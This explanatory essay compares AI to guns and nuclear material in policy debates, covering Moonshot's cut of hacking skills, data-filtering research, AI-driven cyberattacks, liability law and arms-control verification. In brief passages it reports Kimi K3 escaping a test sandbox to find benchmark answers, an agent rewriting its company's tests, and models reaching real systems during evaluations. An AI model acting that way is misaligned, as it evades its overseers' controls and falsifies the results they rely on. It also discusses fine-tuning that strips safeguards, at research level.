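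Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, by Moonshot's count, the older K3 solved 33.3% and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

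Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, had found in a preliminary assessment that K3 was well below the most recent frontier models at hacking. The additional training therefore turned a fairly weak hacking model into a strong one.

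Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. This argument about marginal risk leaves out the fact that the developer of a hosted model can close an attacker's account. So a slightly weaker open model could still be more useful to some attackers.

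Both versions of K3.1 Pro took the same test, so the difference in their scores came from the models and not from anyone's intentions. The ability to write exploits is therefore a property of the model, even if its harmfulness depends on use. Reducing that ability limits every user, whatever their purpose, whereas training a model to refuse works only if the model recognises a bad request. The request for an email to the accounts clerk contains nothing that marks it as bad.

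For the same reason, removing an ability also affects people with good purposes. Moonshot could not weaken the model only for attackers, so the released version is also less likely to produce a working exploit for a defender who needs one to show that a flaw is serious.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusals are especially fragile in open models because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model would resist longer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

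Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Another used a second model to review flagged documents in the last stage of training, to keep the harmless ones. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, but the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

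O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards.

A determined attacker could fine-tune the model for longer at little extra cost, since the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. They did not test whether getting such data would be a serious obstacle for a real weapons programme.

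Filtering was also ineffective when the models could look up the answer. In an "open-book" test, the filtered models performed well when researchers gave them the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics prevented this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book material succeeded against every model.

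These results may explain why Moonshot's cuts had a limited effect. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents. Writing an exploit depends much more on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and Moonshot's test supplied the source code. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

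O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to work as well on propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models that had seen less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to avoid it. Filtering may therefore keep a model from learning a method without making it any less likely to help someone who supplies the instructions.

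Later research has made lost knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Medicine was a convenient substitute for dangerous knowledge, but it also shows how much useful knowledge a badly drawn filter could remove, since few people would want a general-purpose model that knows no medicine.

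Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on the missing genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, and that nobody had measured how well filtering resists tampering in such biological models.

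Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, acknowledge that filtering training data is hard to get right for dual-use information. Developers mainly care about what users can get from a model, but filtering changes the model's underlying abilities. Rathi and Radford still consider filtering safer than relying on the weak safeguards that developers add after training. They found that a developer could restore the filtered material fairly efficiently, but that this would remain expensive for an adversary.

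That makes it possible to offer different versions to different users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge. The model would be safer by default, and the company would decide who could use the database, much as an official decides who gets a gun license.

### Which risks does the context argument cover?

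The context argument is strongest when a harmful project consists of ordinary requests, as in phishing and much disinformation. It also applies to some misuse without malice, such as a student using a model to cheat on homework, because the model has no information that the task is homework. The argument is weaker when the output is harmful in itself, or when the project depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can keep out of the model.

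Narayanan and Kapoor developed their argument to address misuse, and they stated this limit. They thought the argument also applied to other failures in many cases, but less strongly. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The agent that rewrote its company's tests is an example, although the company's purpose was easy to infer.

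Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. Checking the testers' intentions would not have prevented the escape. Removing hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro might make a similar escape harder, but it would not train the model not to try.

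## How well does the comparison with firearms hold?

People who compare AI to guns usually have in mind a case where a person asks for something and the system supplies it. That is simpler than the case of Kimi K3, which left its sandbox without being asked. Even for the simpler case, some conclude that as many people as possible should have AI, while others conclude that governments should restrict it.

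### One comparison, two policies

Dylan Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a September 2023 essay for the conservative website American Thinker, argues for wide access to AI. Dean argues that nuclear safety depends on leaving the weapons with a few rational actors, because a nuclear exchange would destroy both sides. Guns are different, in his view, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person, so a society becomes freer and safer when many people own guns. He thinks intelligence works the same way. A defendant without a lawyer is at the prosecutor's mercy, and he believes a second AI system could restore the balance just as a lawyer does. He therefore wants governments to leave open models unregulated and calls for more nonprofit funding of open-source research.

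The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had favored a similar policy three months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which described AI as owned and controlled by people, like any other technology. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he concedes that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but says that people have also used fire and rocks for good and bad. He considers a ban hopeless because AI consists of "math and code", which are far easier to get than plutonium.

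By 2026 this argument had a more powerful advocate, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. His essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety and proposes to give everyone superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He also uses the example of the lawyer, arguing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

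Zuckerberg had already made the argument in the press in late July, and David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026). Wroe compares the plan to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He agrees that access to AI should be fair and wide, but wants elected governments to set the conditions. He argues that Zuckerberg wrongly presents concentrated power as the only alternative to unregulated access.

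The economics writer Noah Smith also thinks that AI resembles a gun, and for him this is a reason to regulate it. In March 2026 he asked, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, why governments treat AI agents differently from guns or tanks. A chatbot could only teach or persuade somebody to do harm, so he did not think of it as a weapon. An agent can carry out the harmful task itself. (Smith's essay also defends the state's monopoly on force, which is a separate argument.)

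Dean and Wroe disagree about guns as well as AI. Dean believes armed citizens make a society safer, while Wroe says gun deaths show otherwise. Even if one of them is right about guns, applying that conclusion to AI requires knowing which features AI shares with guns.

### Purpose and scale

Manufacturers design guns to wound or kill, even if many owners only shoot at targets, while developers design general-purpose models to help with almost anything. Restricting the models would therefore sacrifice many more ordinary benefits than restricting guns. This is the weakest part of the comparison, and it is why Smith considers cars as an alternative. A driver can kill people by steering into a crowd, but governments let the public drive because controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy. Smith expects AI agents to bring large economic gains too.

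In the United States, however, treating AI like cars could mean more regulation of users and makers than treating it like guns, so cars are a poor model for anyone who wants few rules. Drivers have to pass a test and register their vehicles, nearly every state makes them carry insurance, and manufacturers must meet federal crash standards. By contrast, more than half of the states let adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit.

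Smith worries most about how much harm one person could do. He imagines a teenager who bypasses the safeguards on a coding agent and tells it to design a deadly virus with a long incubation period, then find a laboratory to make the virus and post him a sample. No rifle could give its owner so much destructive power. But several things outside the model would also have to go wrong, including a laboratory accepting the order, and Smith doesn't estimate how likely each step is.

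If one person in a million wanted to carry out an attack, such as releasing a virus, giving a capable AI agent to everyone on Earth would equip about 8,300 potential attackers. That number would be the same even if almost all other users were harmless or eager to help. Whether those other users could stop the attacks depends on the kind of attack, since releasing a second virus, for example, would not protect anyone from the first.

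Firearms law already sets stricter rules for more destructive weapons. Smith writes that Americans can own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. This is slightly too strong, because federal law lets private owners register the main gun as a "destructive device", though some states forbid it. Still, nobody may own a nuclear bomb. Regulators could likewise set stricter conditions for more dangerous AI abilities, without deciding whether AI as a whole is a weapon.

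In July, Zuckerberg proposed broad access as the answer to cyberattacks but said that governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. Wroe concludes that if broad access needs an exception for the most dangerous use, it can't be a very reliable strategy for more immediate threats either.

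That doesn't quite follow, since defence may be easier in software than in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. The exception does show that the general principle is not enough. People have to find out what defenders could do with the same model for each kind of attack. In his August essay, Zuckerberg proposed that governments approve new treatments faster and limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

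### Copying, tracing and licensing

Making another rifle takes metal, tools and labour, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them as a file. Running the largest models still requires expensive hardware, so not everyone who has a copy can use it, though smaller models are easier to run. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) describes models, often derived from open ones, that lack the usual safety filters and are hosted on popular platforms alongside legitimate research.

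Andreessen thinks easy copying makes a ban pointless, while Wroe thinks it makes publishing a model's weights reckless, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. Their arguments are partly about different times. A government can do little about a file that thousands of people already have, but a developer can still decide not to publish the next model.

In Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, a gun-rights writer also uses the comparison to argue against licensing. The article responds to ControlAI, a campaign group that wanted to license advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The writer accepts that controls could work for a while, because a secret data centre would be about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But people now print guns at home, and the writer expects falling computing costs to bring advanced AI research within reach of amateurs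 too.

The author would rather keep AI away from critical infrastructure, explosives and most weapons, and limit the resources a program can use. These measures depend less than licences do on knowing who has a copy of the program. With them, a government could reject licences and still regulate AI.

Tracing is easier for some AI systems than for guns. American manufacturers put a serial number on each gun and licensed dealers keep records of their sales, so police can often trace a gun from a crime scene to its first buyer. They may still learn nothing about who fired it. A company that hosts a model can trace a request to an account and close the account, but a gun shop cannot disable a pistol after selling it.

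The company loses this advantage if it publishes the weights or chooses not to look. Zuckerberg writes in an essay that Meta plans a private mode for its personal agents in which even the company cannot see a user's information. He also says there that AI companies should help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. In that mode, Meta could still check who opens an account or watch for unusual volumes of use, but it would lose the most direct evidence of what a customer was doing.

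Andreessen also blurs this difference when he claims that people own and control AI. Downloaded open weights are like a gun in that the maker cannot take them back. A subscriber to a hosted model does not own it, and the developer can change the model or close the account. Licensing subscribers is feasible, especially if the licence covers only unusually dangerous abilities. For open weights, licensing can work only before publication or at a later step that users cannot avoid, such as buying a controlled material.

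### Do armed citizens reduce crime?

Dean's argument holds only if wide gun ownership prevents more violence than it causes, which a few cases of an armed citizen stopping a shooter can't show. The economist John Lott made the best-known case for a similar claim in *More Guns, Less Crime* (1998), arguing that crime fell in states that made it easier to carry concealed handguns.

*Firearms and Violence* (2004), a report by a National Research Council committee, reviewed this research and found that the results changed with the years studied and the other factors considered. It concluded that the evidence could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One committee member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the studies did show a fall in murders.

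Newer research is less favourable to Lott. The 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a regularly updated evidence review by the research organisation RAND, covers "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a carry permit to anyone who meets basic requirements. RAND found "supportive" evidence, its highest grade, that these laws increase both total homicides and firearm homicides.

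Dean argues for wide access to AI on the grounds that wide access to guns works, but the best reviews of the research on carrying guns do not support that premise. These reviews concern changes in the law, so they do not show that any particular person would be safer without a gun, and they provide no direct evidence about AI.

AI would have to protect people in a different way from firearms. An armed citizen may deter a robber who fears being shot, but a hacker on another continent has little reason to fear a small firm's AI system, however capable it is. AI helps the firm mainly by finding and repairing weaknesses, which can work even against attackers who cannot be deterred. The lawyer example has the same problem, because both sides in a trial know who their opponent is and argue in front of a judge who enforces the rules.

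### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Cyberattacks provide the best test of whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. In principle, defenders have large advantages. They can study their own code before an attacker sees it, and one repair to a popular program protects everyone who installs the fix. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists strengthening systems and detecting threats among the ways AI could help.

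There is good evidence that software companies have used some of these advantages. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, though Horne expected one.

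Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns software that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences, so they are directly dual-use. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

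The NCSC found that AI had changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, but it did not find that AI had given attackers new methods. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

Cost alone can make a large difference. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* is the criminal's gain from success and *c* is the cost of trying, an attack is profitable on average when

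*pG* > *c*.

Suppose a criminal has a 1% chance of getting £5,000 from a small company. The attempt is worth £50 on average, so it makes no sense to spend £200 on a human hacker's time. If an AI agent can do the same work for £5, the company and thousands like it become worthwhile targets, even though their security is no worse than before.

Defenders find it harder than attackers to automate their work. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon did not think that ideas for autonomous defence were mature enough to rely on. A criminal may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could do serious harm. Repairs also help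 only those who install them, and many organisations are slow to install them.

On 1 December, the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. A week earlier it had been describing attacks on old weaknesses, and the reassurance that offered may not last.

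These reports make it hard to believe that wide access automatically balances attack and defence, but they do not settle what will happen in the longer term. Zuckerberg predicts that defenders will win once AI can verify that most of the world's code is secure, and nothing in the NCSC's warnings rules this out. Wroe is more concerned about the damage before then, and the events of autumn 2026 support him, though he warns of possible "carnage", which is too strong a word for attacks that were mostly preventable.

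Zuckerberg's plan is also less like Dean's than it first appears. Dean wants ordinary people to have guns and AI partly as a check on the state. Zuckerberg points out that the police and the army have more weapons than the public, and he wants defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. He proposes that companies give governments new models during training, so that officials can repair important systems before the public gets access. This is a sensible way to help defenders, but it works because access is temporarily unequal. Wroe could accept much of the plan and might ask only that governments get a longer head start.

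### The gun makers' shield from lawsuits

American law gives gun makers a protection that some AI developers might like to have. Starting in the late 1990s, many cities sued the gun industry, arguing that its sales practices supplied criminals. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally bars civil lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers for harm resulting from someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

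The protection has exceptions. A victim can sue a shop that supplies a gun to someone the shop should know is likely to misuse it. A company can also be liable if it knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation causes the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

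Victims can also sue over some design defects, but not if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act. In that case, the statute treats the shooter's choice as the only legally relevant cause. This turns the slogan that people, not guns, do the killing into a rule about liability. A legislator might support that rule without accepting Pitt's philosophical defence of the slogan, simply to protect a lawful industry from ruinous lawsuits.

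In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico tried to get around the shield by arguing that American companies had aided illegal gun sales to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels, since the companies knew some dealers were breaking the law but kept supplying them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly shown that the companies took part in the crimes or wanted them to succeed. Knowing that some dealers would break the law, and failing to stop them, did not amount to aiding the crimes.

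That reasoning suits a developer that publishes its model's weights better than one that hosts the model. Once the weights are published, the developer resembles a manufacturer whose product has left the factory. A developer that hosts its model supplies every answer itself, often has a record of the conversation, and can refuse. If a customer describes a planned murder and the model helps, the company is closer to a shop assistant who hears the plan and sells the gun anyway. An exact copy of the shield could therefore reward developers for giving up control, because publishing a model might reduce their legal risk while making misuse harder to stop.

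Several proposals would give AI developers some protection. The closest to the gun law comes from the White House, which asked Congress in its March 2026 legislative recommendations to prevent states from penalising developers when third parties use their models to break the law. This would protect a developer from state action even if reasonable safeguards could have prevented the crime, unless Congress added exceptions like those for guns.

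Illinois's 2026 bill SB 3444 covers disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. It would shield from liability a developer that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability in the cases that worry Smith most. Publishing a safety report is a weak condition, because a company can accurately describe inadequate safeguards.

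Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which she introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, provided the developer publishes technical information about the model. The professional is supposed to understand the tool's limits and check its answers. This is a more plausible reason for moving responsibility to the user than there is for the gun makers' legal shield, but it doesn't apply to a criminal, who has no intention of preventing harm.

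### When a model answers a request

The assumption that harm depends on a person's intention holds up fairly well for AI that only answers requests. A fraudster already wants money before he opens a chatbot, and the scam email it writes does nothing until he sends it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals, although it will probably make those actors faster and more efficient. Checking users, tracing misuse and punishing criminals therefore remain sensible for such systems, and the first two are easier with hosted models than with guns.

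But a model can refuse a request, whereas a gun fires for anyone who pulls the trigger. Zuckerberg would have models refuse less often. He wants agents to share their user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits, and complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. That refusal sounds excessive. But if developers also removed the safety limits, a model would become much more like a gun, because the user's wishes alone would determine what it did.

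The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when people also need to be able to control the systems. Dean's and Andreessen's arguments also leave out the need for control. Martin recounts that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems, although the testers were only evaluating them.

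## Can AI be controlled like nuclear material?

Dean preferred comparing AI to guns rather than nuclear weapons because the nuclear comparison leads to a policy he opposes, in which only a few governments hold the technology. But many influential people have made the nuclear comparison. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants.

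### How nuclear control works

The highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb is hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, while bomb designers want about 90%, which takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but extracting it requires chemically separating it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

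These plants are large enough for foreign intelligence agencies to find many of them. But an American official pointed out in 1967 that outsiders usually could not tell what went on inside without an inspection. IAEA inspectors therefore compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running. They try to detect quickly the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, amounts the agency considers roughly enough for a bomb.

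States accept the inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The bargain has sometimes failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

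### What would be the uranium of AI?

Advanced chips are the closest match to nuclear material. Klyman and Piliero note that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. Very few companies can make the best chips, so governments can apply controls at only a few places.

Unlike uranium, chips are not radioactive, so a smuggled crate of them is harder to detect. They also have no equivalent of enrichment to indicate their intended use. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% has strong grounds for suspicion, but the same chip can be used to recommend films or to help design a missile.

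Data centres, like enrichment plants, are big and use a lot of electricity. But an inspector inside one would need access to the software to learn what the machines were computing. An operator can also spread a job across several sites.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for model weights. A developer can hand over a model and still have it, unlike a state that hands over a bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Chip controls can delay the training of such a model, but they do much less to limit its use once the weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

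The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but it is of little use without fissile material. In AI, knowledge can partly replace chips, because a better training method reduces the number a developer needs. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules.

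Some writers have also tried to copy the nuclear bargain. O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and together deny chips to states that stayed out. The offer is less attractive if outsiders can get something similar without joining. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero observed that anyone could download many models only one generation behind the best.

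### What researchers use the comparison for

Researchers still compare AI with nuclear technology despite these mismatches. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, and by following up references. The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

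Few of these works support copying a nuclear institution outright. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress how hard it would be to monitor software that changes quickly and is spread among private companies. They also note that no event has produced agreement about the danger of AI the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful for other purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states, and examples of what can go wrong. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Finally, because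 governments seriously discussed such a plan, it is easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but the analogy can hardly fail if a policy counts as a useful lesson whether or not it transfers to AI. Hatz also selected works because they drew lessons from the nuclear case, so the sample leaves out researchers who considered that case and found nothing useful for AI.

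The most optimistic group of studies in the review covers reactors and other hazardous industries rather than bombs. Nuclear power regulators require operators to show that risks stay below set limits, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. A reactor can melt down even when its operators all want it to run safely, so regulators cannot rely on screening people for bad intentions. Reactor safety is therefore a better guide than non-proliferation to AI failures that nobody intends.

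The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* likens AI to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate and food disruptions that could follow a nuclear war. Its examples of harm are disinformation, polarisation and a weakening sense of shared reality. Guarding particular sites or counting chips would do little about such harms, because they build up across millions of ordinary uses.

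### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies nuclear thinking most directly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper proposes that the United States strengthen its own AI industry, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and rely on deterrence between great powers.

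Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a state that aggressively seeks sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Because each side knows this, the threat should deter both from seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

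Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can afford to wait because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may face a rival it can no longer stop, so it has a reason to strike early and on poor information. It would also have to decide when ordinary AI development had become a bid for dominance. That is harder to recognize than a missile launch, which is fairly clear, because a training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better office assistant or a decisive military advantage.

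Another study in Hatz's review suggests that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If credible, those threats would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Even successful sabotage might only cause a delay, since a developer with copies of its weights and code elsewhere could start again.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more convincing when they expect governments to consider sabotage, with or without a written doctrine. That prospect is a reason to agree in advance on what each side would regard as threatening, but it is weaker evidence that the result would be stable.

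### Which technologies can treaties control?

A treaty would be safer than mutual sabotage, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Hickey's idea of distinguishability, or how easily other states can tell military from civilian use, comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They use it with a second variable to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others.

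Distinguishability depends on what a technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed along different paths, where states deploy it, and how fast they could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to become highly integrated.

Each variable affects inspections differently. Let *r* be the least intrusive monitoring that would reliably catch a cheat, and *t* the most intrusive monitoring that a state would tolerate. States can verify a treaty only if

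*r* ≤ *t*.

When civilian and military uses look alike, *r* rises, because inspectors need a closer look. When a technology is highly integrated, *t* falls, because inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn about many other weapons and commercial products. Combining the variables gives four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Monitoring from a distance or limited inspections (warships) |
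| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections that states can tolerate (nuclear technology) | Agreement very unlikely (anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe compared these predictions with the history of 24 weapons technologies. Long-range rockets are a good test because they changed category. In 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites to verify a freeze on missiles, since the two used similar rockets and launch pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections.

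Klyman and Piliero see a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear programmes, which seems to conflict with Vaynman and Volpe's view that the two are hard to tell apart. Both views are partly right, because an inspector with a measuring device can see the difference but it is often invisible from outside. Klyman and Piliero go too far in saying that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to recycle reactor fuel. Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections can still work because they reveal little about a country's other military forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would commit industrial espionage, but only within the nuclear industry.

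AI belongs in the category of technology that is hardest to control. Hickey rates foundation models as highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish, and Vaynman and Volpe expect that states will be unable to agree on limits to military AI. An inspector might need to examine a model's inner workings to learn its purpose, and the same model or code could be running in banks, hospitals and command centres.

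The prediction is strongest for a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, because only such a treaty requires inspectors to tell the two apart. A limit on the size of all training runs would avoid that problem. Inspectors would need to measure computing power, which is a physical quantity, and one study in Hatz's review argues that focusing on chips could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. But the limit would also hold back civilian uses, which integration makes especially valuable.

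Inspectors would still need a way to measure computing without learning secrets. Fujimoto and Benz describe a precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors would need such a method to enforce a limit on dangerous behaviour, though not to enforce a size limit.

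Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they have, and Klyman and Piliero agree. One precedent is the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships each side could have. Such rules still apply when technology changes, but other states can respond to a violation only after it has happened.

### Who possesses a rented chip?

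Export controls do not need a rival's consent, which helps explain why governments have relied on them while treaties have made no progress. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which held that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping the rentals after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

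A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

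"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The threshold is therefore about

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

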